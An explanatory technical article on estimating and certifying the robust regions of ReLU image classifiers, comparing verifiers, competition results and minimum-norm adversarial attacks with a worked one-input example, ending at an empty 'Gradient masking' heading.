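# Estimating the robust regions of neural networks from adversarial examples and gradients, without a verifier

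## Robust regions, certificates and estimates

A robust region of a neural network classifier is a set of inputs on which the network provably gives the same answer. Interest in such regions dates from about 2013, when researchers found that deep networks have adversarial examples, which are images with a change, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the network misclassify them. A robust region contains no adversarial examples. Programs called verifiers can prove this for fairly small networks. For larger networks the proofs take too long, so researchers use adversarial examples and gradients, which take relatively little computation to obtain at almost any network size. Adversarial examples show where a region must end. Gradients measure how fast the network's scores change as the input moves, which suggests how far away the edge is. The result is an estimated region, which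 researchers have reason to believe is robust but have not proved robust.

### The classifier and its margin

Most of the work concerns feed-forward ReLU networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. Every layer except the last then applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one entry of a layer, and it is on when its ReLU receives a positive number and off otherwise. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

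A ReLU network behaves as a linear function as long as no neuron switches on or off, because only multiplication by constants and addition remain. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) uses the fact that each input is therefore surrounded by a polyhedron, a flat-sided region, on which the network is linear. Such a polyhedron is usually called a linear region, and these regions together cover the network's input space.

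The margin F(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The network classifies x correctly when F(x) is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. Inputs where F(x) is zero, so that the correct class ties with another, form the decision boundary. Robustness over a region depends on the smallest margin in it. If that minimum is positive, the network labels every input in the region correctly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) and *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, both formulate verification as finding this minimum.

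An adversarial example is an input that is close to a reference input but that the network classifies differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) requires the predicted class to change, while *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) requires the prediction to differ from the true label. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies the reference input correctly, and a reference input that the network misclassifies has no robust region worth looking for.

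### Balls and the boundary distance

Closeness is commonly measured with the L∞ norm or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, which for an image means any single pixel. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The two can differ greatly, so a robust radius means little unless its norm is stated. For example, a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and adding 0.1 to the brightness of every pixel is a change of size 0.1 in L∞ but 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in L2. Changing one pixel by 0.9 is a change of size 0.9 in both norms.

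The ball of radius r around x contains every input whose distance from x is at most r. It is round in L2 and a box in L∞. Some definitions leave out the ball's surface, which matters only when a tie or an adversarial example lies exactly on it. For images, Tjeng and colleagues also require pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white.

The boundary distance d* is the exact distance from x to the nearest input with a different label, in a stated norm. A ball around x is robust if its radius is below d* and not robust if its radius is above d*. Weng and colleagues call d* the minimum adversarial distortion, and *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) calls it the "local robustness bound". Each input has its own d*, so the same network can have a large d* at one handwritten seven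 and a tiny one at another.

### A network with one input

A network small enough to work out by hand has one input x, two hidden neurons and the margin

F(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1).

One way to build it is to give the correct class the score on the right-hand side and its only rival a constant score of zero. The reference input is x = 0.5. There the first neuron receives 0.5 and is on, the second receives −0.5 and is off, and the margin is 2 − 0.5 − 0 = 1.5. The two neurons can switch only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the network has three linear regions:

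| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | off | off | 2 |
| x between 0 and 1 | on | off | 2 − x |
| x above 1 | on | on | 5 − 4x |

The last entry is 2 − x − 3(x − 1) multiplied out. To the right of the reference input, the margin falls from 1.5 to 1 at x = 1. The second neuron then becomes active, and the margin falls four times as fast, reaching zero where 5 − 4x = 0, at x = 1.25. To the left, the margin rises to 2 at x = 0 and stays at 2 for all smaller x, so no boundary lies on that side. The nearest boundary is therefore at x = 1.25, and d* = 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75.

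For a one-dimensional input, the L2 and L∞ norms coincide, since both equal |x′ − x|, and a ball is an interval. The classes tie at 1.25 and misclassification begins just beyond it, so the distances of misclassified inputs from x approach 0.75 without reaching it.

### What a proof and an attack each establish

Suppose that someone has proved the ball of radius r free of adversarial examples. Then the nearest adversarial example cannot lie closer than r, so r is at most d*. Now suppose that someone has found an adversarial example at distance a. The nearest one is at most as far away as this one, so d* is at most a. Put together:

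certified radius ≤ d* ≤ distance to any adversarial example found.

Weng and colleagues formally define both bounds, but their definition of the upper bound has an inequality reversed. It requires an adversarial example at or beyond the bound, when it should require one at or within it. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same ordering in terms of tools: attacks find upper bounds on the smallest harmful perturbation but cannot show that these are tight, while verifiers establish lower bounds.

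An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, usually by following gradients. On the one-input network, an attack might return x′ = 1.5, where F = −1. This is 1.0 away from the input 0.5, so d* is at most 1.0. A better attack might return 1.3, where F = −0.2, and lower the bound to 0.8. No attack can lower it below 0.75. Each adversarial example is proof of an upper bound. For example, the ball of radius 0.8 around 0.5 contains a misclassified input, so any robust ball around 0.5 must have a smaller radius.

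The ball also has the same radius in every direction, so the nearest unsafe input limits it on all sides. Every input to the left of 0.5 is safe, but a ball centred on 0.5 can extend only 0.75 to the left because inputs on the right limit its radius. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, object to balls for this reason, describing them as tiny regions confined by their adversarial examples, and instead define regions by which neurons are on or off.

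*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that a failed attack at radius ε does not guarantee safety at ε. Robustness is a claim about every input in the ball of radius ε, and an attack examines only some of them. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) call it invalid to infer "the model is robust" from "the attack failed", because this confuses a failed heuristic search with a statement about all inputs.

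The one-input network shows how easily this goes wrong. The ball of radius 0.8 runs from −0.3 to 1.3, and the network misclassifies only the inputs between 1.25 and 1.3, one thirty-second of the ball's length. Ten inputs drawn at random from the ball all miss that strip about 73% of the time. Real attacks are much better than random draws, and a gradient-following attack that stepped to the right would find the strip quickly. But real attacks can still miss misclassified inputs. Tjeng and colleagues point to defences that seemed successful on publication but that later attacks defeated. Each had survived the attacks its inventors tried.

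### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier takes a network, a region and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026), the verifier returns either "true", or "false" with a counterexample. For local robustness, the counterexample is an adversarial example. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) instead treats verification as a search for an input in the region that produces an undesired output. The answer is "SAT" if such an input exists and "UNSAT" if none does, so "UNSAT" certifies robustness.

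Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines correctly whether a region is robust, by computing the smallest margin in the region or at least its sign. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on that margin, which takes less computation. If the bound is positive, the region is proven robust, but if it is negative, the region may or may not be robust.

In the one-input network, the ball of radius 0.6 around 0.5 runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and the smallest margin in it is F(1.1) = 0.6. An incomplete verifier that computed a lower bound of 0.2 on this margin would certify the ball. A cruder one that computed −0.3 would establish nothing, even though the ball is robust. Practical tools distinguish this inconclusive result from a proof that the ball is not robust. For example, α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) present in *Bridging Control with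 Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

The two kinds of verifier overlap in practice. Ren and colleagues describe branch and bound, the standard way to make an incomplete verifier complete. When the verifier cannot settle a problem, branch and bound splits the problem in two, for instance by treating one neuron's on and off cases separately, and tries again on each part, where the bounds are usually tighter. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, since it leaves some queries undecided. For one MNIST classifier and changes of at most 0.1 in L∞, their verifier had enough time to settle every test image. It found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and a certificate for the rest.

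A verifier checks one radius at a time, but repeated queries can narrow down the distance d*. On the one-input network, the search starts from a certified radius of 0.4 and an adversarial example at distance 1.0, and each query tests the midpoint of the remaining interval. At 0.7 the smallest margin is F(1.2) = 0.2, so the verifier certifies the ball. At 0.85 it finds a counterexample, since F(1.35) = −0.4. At 0.775 it finds another, since F(1.275) = −0.1. After these three queries, d* must lie between 0.7 and 0.775, and each further query halves the interval. Elsaleh and colleagues treat this search for the largest safe radius as a standard use of a verifier.

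With an incomplete verifier, the search stalls once the verifier starts returning "unknown", and the remaining gap between the certified radius and the distance found by an attack can be wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports such gaps in L∞ for ten MNIST images, comparing certified radii from incomplete verifiers with distances found by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient while staying inside a ball. The certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack distances for networks with normal or adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), and less than 1.5 times smaller for networks trained to make such proofs easy. Ten images is a small sample, but a factor of five leaves d* poorly determined, and the two bounds alone don't show whether the proof was loose or the attack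 was weak.

### Certificates and estimates

A certificate is a proof that a given region contains no adversarial example. The radius it covers may be far smaller than d*, but the certificate is correct unless the proof or the software has a mistake. An estimate has no such guarantee, and the ways it can be wrong depend on how it was obtained.

An attack distance is either equal to d* or larger, by the ordering above. Any error from using it as an estimate of d* therefore makes the network look safer than it is. Goodfellow (2018) observes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that attacks give an upper bound, while a security guarantee needs a lower bound.

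A gradient estimate can err in either direction. It divides the margin at the reference input by the slope there, which gives the distance at which the margin would reach zero if the slope stayed constant. But the slope may differ further out. The estimate is too large if the margin falls gently at first and steeply later, and too small if it falls steeply at first and then levels off. The gradient at a single input is not enough to tell which case applies.

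Weng and colleagues prove that dividing the margin by the local Lipschitz constant gives a radius free of adversarial examples. The constant is the steepest rate at which F changes anywhere in a given ball, and the result holds as long as the radius does not exceed that of the ball. Certifying a radius this way requires knowing the constant or a proven upper limit on it. Their score, CLEVER, instead estimates the constant from gradients at randomly sampled inputs, so it is not a certificate. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) describes CLEVER as reflecting how robust different networks are, but does not count it as a certified lower bound. Goodfellow objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," and gives the counterexample of a network with a staircase-like step at its input. Nearly every sampled gradient is zero, so the network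 gets a high robustness score even though adversarial examples lie close by.

Adversarial examples and certificates can still refute an estimate. A gradient estimate is too large if it exceeds the distance to a known adversarial example, and it can then be reduced to that distance. It is too small if it falls below a radius that a verifier has certified, and the certified radius can then replace it. Between those two limits, neither the example nor the certificate can correct the estimate.

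## Why exact verification stops at modest networks

Given enough time, a complete verifier can close the gap between a certified radius and an attack distance. The time it needs depends mainly on how many neurons could be on for some inputs in the region and off for others, because the verifier may have to examine every combination of their states.

### Bounding and splitting

Take the one-input network again, F(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1), and the ball of radius 0.7 around 0.5. The ball runs from −0.2 to 1.2. Over that interval the first neuron receives values from −0.2 to 1.2, and the second receives values from −1.2 to 0.2. Both ranges include positive and negative numbers, so both neurons are undecided. Two undecided neurons give four combinations:

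| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs in the ball | Lowest F |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.2 to 0 | 2 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| on | on | 1 to 1.2 | 0.2 |
| off | on | none | – |

The last combination is empty because x would have to be below 0 and above 1 at once. F is linear on each of the others, so its lowest value on each lies at an endpoint. The lowest value overall is 0.2, at x = 1.2, which certifies the ball because it is positive. With more inputs, the pieces are polyhedra instead of intervals, and finding the lowest margin on each is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

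Verifiers try to avoid listing the combinations by computing a bound first. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the range of each neuron's output and assumes that all neurons take their worst values at once. Here ReLU(x) is at most 1.2 and ReLU(x − 1) is at most 0.2, so F is at least 2 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.2. This bound certifies the ball without splitting, but only because both neurons happen to have their worst values at the same input, x = 1.2.

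A small change to the network spoils this. Let the second neuron raise the margin instead of lowering it: G(x) = 1.1 − ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1). On the same ball, interval arithmetic combines the first neuron's largest output, 1.2, with the second neuron's smallest, 0, and arrives at a lower bound of −0.1. No input produces both of those outputs, but the bound is negative and so proves nothing. The verifier now splits on the second neuron:

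- If it is off, x is at most 1, so ReLU(x) is at most 1 and G is at least 0.1.
- If it is on, x lies between 1 and 1.2, so the first neuron is on too. G is then the linear function 2x − 1.9, whose lowest value is 0.1, at x = 1.

Both cases are positive, so the ball is robust. This is a minimal example of branch and bound. The search must finish, because each split settles at least one more neuron, and the network is linear on any piece where every neuron is settled.

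Tjeng and colleagues give the same search to a general-purpose optimisation solver. Suppose that an undecided neuron receives a value t between l and u and outputs y. They add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ t − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = t, so the neuron is on, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. If a may instead take any value between 0 and 1, the whole problem becomes a linear program whose solution is a lower bound on the margin. This bound can be loose because the relaxed constraints allow outputs that the neuron cannot produce. At x = 0.5, the second neuron of the running example receives −0.5 and outputs 0, but with l = −1.2 and u = 0.2 the relaxed constraints allow any output up to 0.1. This slack accumulates from layer to layer, and splitting removes it.

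### How the number of cases grows

With k undecided neurons, there are up to 2^k combinations to check. Ten neurons give 1,024. Fifty give about 10^15, which would take about 36 years to check at a million a second, and each additional neuron doubles the time. Many of these combinations may never occur, whatever the input. For example, a layer of k neurons that receives a single input value can divide the number line into at most k + 1 pieces, so at most k + 1 combinations occur. But a layer with at least as many input values as neurons can produce all 2^k combinations, and an MNIST image has 784 input values.

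Only undecided neurons, those that are on for some inputs in the ball and off for others, make exact verification harder, and their number depends on the radius. For example, the ball of radius 0.4 around 0.5 runs from 0.1 to 0.9, where the first neuron is always on and the second is always off. The network is linear there, so a verifier finishes in one step. Verifying a network can therefore be easy at a small radius but infeasible at a larger one.

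In the early years of the field, Tjeng and colleagues could verify properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than any earlier complete verifier had managed, because a large fraction of those ReLUs provably never switched within the ball. To establish this quickly, their verifier runs interval arithmetic first and uses slower linear programs only for neurons that are still undecided. On an MNIST network whose training had made it easy to certify, with changes of at most 0.1 in L∞, verification took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and the solver did not have to branch at all for at least half of the images. When the researchers computed the neurons' ranges over all valid images instead of just the ball, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the search visited about 650 cases per image instead of two.

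### Why no algorithm is fast on every network

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a ball contains an adversarial example is in NP because the example itself is the evidence, and checking it takes one run of the network. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, extending a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues on more general properties of ReLU networks. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has such an algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

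The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Solving the puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network can add up one such neuron per clause and change its answer only when the total is zero. An adversarial example is then a solution to the puzzle, so an attack that found one whenever one existed would solve 3-SAT.

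Proving that a ball contains no adversarial example is the complementary problem, which Marro and Lombardi show is coNP-complete. A single input is enough to refute robustness, but unless NP equals coNP, which few researchers expect, some proofs of robustness must be longer than any polynomial in the size of the network.

Approximating the radius is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of d*, however small, on every ReLU network. Their result measures distance in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. It also implies, under the same assumption, that no polynomial-time estimator can stay within a fixed factor of the true distance on every network.

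These results all concern the worst case. Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proof without considering how likely training is to produce them, and they note that average-case results are still very hard to obtain. Experiments are therefore needed to show how large a trained network verifiers can handle.

### What verifiers handled in 2025

The main experiments come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. The figures below come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Each problem has its own time limit, and the limits within one benchmark add up to at most six hours.

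One benchmark used the networks from the hardness proof, or networks much like them. It consisted of 100 random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU networks. Three of the seven tools solved all 100, while another solved only 18. Evidently, a problem of this size is not hard for a good verifier just because it belongs to an NP-complete family.

Trained image classifiers gave more trouble. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled problems at these rates:

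| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% of 186 |
| ViT (image transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62.5% of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 64.5% of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 87.5% of 200 |

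On the 16 benchmarks in the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 problems, about 95%. All but one of the 124 failures came from three image benchmarks. The percentages for image networks are somewhat pessimistic, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the three in the table, had removed images that a basic bound could certify. But the networks were chosen with verifiers in mind. The two image transformers have only two or three layers, classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and were tested against changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

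Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its problems. Some of those problems allowed changes to every pixel, but others allowed a change to only one, which leaves a verifier little to search. The networks in a benchmark called Relusplitter had at most 625,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN settled 78% of its problems and the next best tool settled 35%. This benchmark consisted of existing networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more undecided neurons, along with some of the originals.

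Recent work tries to reduce the computation needed for each step of the search. For systems with few inputs, α,β-CROWN can split the input box instead of the neurons. As Li and colleagues explain, it cuts the box along one coordinate, bounds both parts and repeats, while a GPU processes many boxes at once. Halving every side produces 32 boxes for a five-input system but 2^784 for a ball around an MNIST image, so splitting on neurons is usually better for images. The 2025 version also discards parts of the region that it has already proved safe, which its developers say can cut the running time by more than half on some control problems.

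Another approach, from *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026), is to apply a fast incomplete verifier to every input and a slower, tighter one only where the fast one fails. On an MNIST network, this took 72 minutes in total, compared with 156 for the slow verifier alone. It also certified 36% of the images rather than 22%, because the slow verifier had failed to converge on some images that the fast one could certify. At most 48% of the images could have been robust, so even on MNIST the status of up to 12% remained open.

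### Attacks before proofs

A counterexample settles a query without a proof, so verifiers often run an attack first. NNV, for example, begins by sampling inputs. If none is a counterexample, it attempts a proof, usually with a rough bound, then tighter ones, and finally an exact analysis. Attacks can account for much of what a verifier settles. On one benchmark of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and street-number classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 153 of 180 problems, 131 with counterexamples and 22 with proofs.

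A failed attack does not prove that a region is safe. One competitor, SobolBox, spreads sample inputs evenly over the region, refines the most extreme ones by local search, and reports the region as safe if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox returned at least 795 such verdicts on the sentence classifiers, and other tools produced counterexamples to 382 of them, nearly half, counting counterexamples that hold to within a rounding tolerance of one millionth. These networks have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer, so size does not explain the failures.

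### When a certificate is wrong

Verifiers are large programs, and some of their certificates are false. These errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answers to difficult problems. The α,β-CROWN team therefore built SoundnessBench, a set of 50 problems that each contain an adversarial example that is hard for standard attacks such as PGD to find. Since every problem has a counterexample, any certificate is false. In 2025 NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 of the counterexamples but issued 12 false certificates. CORA, which came fourth, found none and issued 18 false certificates. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had designed the test, found all 50 counterexamples.

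False certificates also occurred on ordinary problems. NNV certified 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, far more than any other tool, but other tools found counterexamples to 19 of those it certified. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain this. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. On the main track, the organisers found no wrong answers from α,β-CROWN or nnenum, another entrant.

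Rounding causes a subtler problem. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different hardware may order the sums in a network differently, so the same weights can give slightly different scores. When the margin is very close to zero, whether a ball is robust can therefore depend partly on the machine. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that made a network fail on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier competitions. They scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. PyRAT, whose developers say it accounts for rounding, had no errors under the strict rule and two under the tolerant one.

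The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output their proofs, so that a separate, simpler program can check them. For now, an attack is a useful check on a certificate, because an adversarial example inside a certified region proves that the verifier made a mistake or that the network it analysed differs from the one that ran.

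## The nearest adversarial example as an estimate of the radius

The distance to an adversarial example is a good estimate of d* only if the attack has found an example about as near as the nearest one. Minimum-norm attacks search directly for the smallest change that makes the network err. Fixed-budget attacks search a ball of a given radius for any misclassified input, so they yield a useful distance only when run at several radii.

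### Projected gradient descent with a search over radii

PGD is the best-known fixed-budget attack. It starts at the reference input, or at a random input in the ball, and computes the gradient of a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It then takes a step that should raise the loss, moves back to the nearest input in the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. In L2 the step follows the gradient and has a fixed length. In L∞ every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Each step takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

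Nothing in PGD keeps the change small, apart from the ball itself. To get a distance from such attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, double the radius when the attack fails and halve it when the attack succeeds. Once they have one failure and one success, they bisect. On the running example, F(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) at x = 0.5, a search that starts at radius 0.4 goes like this:

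| Radius | Furthest input to the right | F there | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | fails |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.2 | succeeds |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | fails |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | fails |

Further steps would converge to 0.75. Unlike the bisection with a verifier, this search proves only the upper end of the interval, 0.8. If PGD had missed an adversarial example at 0.7, the search would have tested only larger radii from then on.

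The search also splits the available computation among the radii it tries. AttackBench allows 2,000 passes per image and ten radii, which leaves about 100 PGD steps for each radius. The step size matters too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tried six step sizes on several networks and chose a tenth of the radius for L∞ and a quarter for L2 because these worked best on average.

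### The Carlini-Wagner penalty

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack puts the distance and the misclassification into one formula. Its L2 version, in slightly simplified form, uses gradient descent to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(F(x′), 0),

where c is a positive weight. The second term is a penalty that the attack pays for as long as the network still classifies x′ correctly. If c is too small, a tiny change with no misclassification is the cheapest option. On the running example with c = 0.2, descent from 0.5 settles at 0.6, where the margin is still 1.4. With c = 2 it goes all the way to the boundary at 1.25. Beyond that point the penalty is zero and only the distance term is left, so the next steps lead back towards 0.5.

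With an intermediate weight, c = 0.6, descent can stop before it reaches the boundary. The formula has its lowest value, 0.5625, at the boundary, but descent from 0.5 gets stuck at 0.8, where the value is 0.81. This happens because the margin falls too gently between 0 and 1 to offset the extra distance. It starts to fall steeply only at 1, which descent never reaches.

Nobody knows the right c in advance, so the attack searches for it, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. It runs a separate descent for each value of c and keeps the closest misclassified input. Cinà and colleagues report that most implementations default to 10,000 steps, a number they had to reduce to fit the descents and the search for c into 2,000 passes.

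### DeepFool's repeated linearisation

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2016) has no weight or radius to tune. It linearises the network around the current input and moves to the nearest point where the linearised margin is zero. With several rival classes, it computes this point for each and moves to the closest. If the network still classifies the new input correctly, DeepFool repeats the step from there.

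At 0.5 the margin of the running example is 1.5 and its slope is −1, so DeepFool's first step goes to 2.0, where the margin is −3. That input is misclassified, so DeepFool stops and returns a distance of 1.5, twice the exact value. The step is too long because the second neuron, which is off at 0.5, turns on at 1 and makes the margin fall faster than it does in the linearisation.

Bisecting the segment corrects this. The midpoint of 0.5 and 2.0 is 1.25, which happens to lie on the boundary, so one halving gives the exact distance of 0.75. It usually takes more halvings, but ten shrink the uncertainty about a thousandfold, and each needs one forward pass and no gradient.

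The result is exact only because the running example has one input, so there is only one path to the right. With more inputs, bisection finds the boundary along one line, and the nearest boundary may lie in another direction. For instance, if the boundary is flat and at distance 1, and the segment meets it at 45 degrees, bisection returns 1.41. DeepFool's path is often slanted like this because each jump is the shortest from the current input, regardless of where the path began.

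DeepFool is appealing because it is fast. Cinà and colleagues tested attacks in L2 on an undefended network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. DeepFool's original code used about 28 passes per image, while the best attack used over 1,100.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein designed the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) to keep DeepFool's linearisation but stay near the original input. Each iteration goes as follows:

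1. Linearise the margin at the current input. The points where the linearised margin is zero form a flat approximate boundary.
2. Find the point on this boundary nearest to the current input, and the point on it nearest to the original input, both within the allowed pixel range.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points.
4. If the network misclassifies the new input, record its distance from the original and then go a tenth of the way back towards the original.

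The weight on the original input's point grows with the current input's distance from the flat boundary, but Croce and Hein cap it, at 0.1 on small images, because the linearisation is reliable only near the current input and the original may be far away. They also overshoot each move by 5% to help cross the real boundary, and finish with three interpolation steps between the best adversarial example and the original.

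On the running example, leaving out the overshoot, FAB first jumps from 0.5 to 2.0, as DeepFool does. It records a distance of 1.5 and moves back to 1.85. The slope there is −4 and the margin is −2.4, so the next linearisation puts the boundary at 1.85 − 0.6 = 1.25, which is the exact boundary.

The pull towards the original shows up only when the input has two or more coordinates. Suppose the original is at (0, 0), the boundary is the line where the second coordinate is 1, and a random start has put the current input at (1, 0.5). DeepFool's step would lead to (1, 1), at an L2 distance of 1.41 from the original. FAB takes a weighted average of (1, 1) and (0, 1), the boundary point nearest to the original, and moves to (0.9, 1), at distance 1.35. The next round reduces the distance to 1.24. FAB continues along the boundary, and the distance approaches the exact value of 1.

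Each iteration of FAB takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass has to compute a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Croce and Hein also offer a version that targets one rival class at a time. FAB misses the nearest adversarial example when it moves along one part of the boundary while a nearer part lies elsewhere. Random restarts help, each starting from a random input whose distance from the original is half the smallest adversarial distance found so far.

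Croce and Hein compared attacks by robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and on which the attack fails within a given radius, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure. In L2 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with six networks and five radii each, FAB with 100 restarts gave the lowest figure in 23 of the 30 cases, ties included, and PGD with 100 restarts did so in 11. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was best in 14 of 15 cases, though FAB trailed the best attack by only 1.5 percentage points on average. FAB saves time because one run covers every radius. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it took 12,093 seconds, while PGD took 31,900 seconds for five radii.

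### Which attacks now find the smallest distances

AttackBench compared 20 attacks on the same images and the same nine networks, with the same limit on passes through the network. For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest distance at which any attack had found an adversarial example. An attack's "optimality" is 100% if it matches that distance on every image.

On CIFAR-10, two variants of APGD, a version of PGD with adaptive step sizes, scored highest in L∞, at 97.6% and 97.5%. In L2, APGD tied at 92.9% with DDN, a minimum-norm attack that shrinks its ball after each success and enlarges it after each failure. So a fixed-budget attack with a search over radii can do as well as attacks designed to find small changes. DeepFool's implementations were among the worst in both norms. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks use only the gradient's direction, and none uses a fixed step size.

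The choice of software could matter as much as the choice of attack. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, five implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored between 44.8% and 95.2% in L2. In L1, APGD scored about 91% in its authors' code but 26% in a popular library. The library's version made five random starts by default instead of one and ran out of passes before trying small radii.

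More recent work combines attacks. The smallest of several upper bounds on d* is still an upper bound, so adding an attack to a pool cannot make the estimate worse. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds pools from seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of APGD that adjusts its radius as it runs and so needs no outer search. Its algorithm repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack improves the pool most per pass. In L∞, the algorithm gave most of a 12,000-pass budget to two attacks, this version of APGD and PDPGD. In L2, it spread the passes more widely and gave the largest share to PDGD, a relative of PDPGD.

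Scionis and colleagues compared these pools with AutoAttack, the standard fixed pool of two variants of APGD, plus FAB and Square. On 13 networks not used to build the pools, the 12,000-pass version matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 in L2 and on 10 in L∞. At the single radius that most L∞ evaluations use, AutoAttack was still slightly better on eight of the 13. Optimality here measures how close an attack's distances are to the best ones that their own attacks found, which favours their pools somewhat. It also doesn't account for adversarial examples that every attack missed. Increasing the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 passes raised average optimality in L∞ only from 99.3% to 99.6%, which could mean that the distances are nearly exact, or that the attacks all miss the same closer examples.

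Scionis and colleagues point out that extra passes can only lower a network's apparent robustness. They conclude that if a new defence looks weaker after 4,000 passes than an established one does after 12,000, testers can reject it without running more passes. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it doesn't prove that the new defence is weaker, because the established defence's distances are also upper bounds and a better attack might lower them further.

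### Gradient masking

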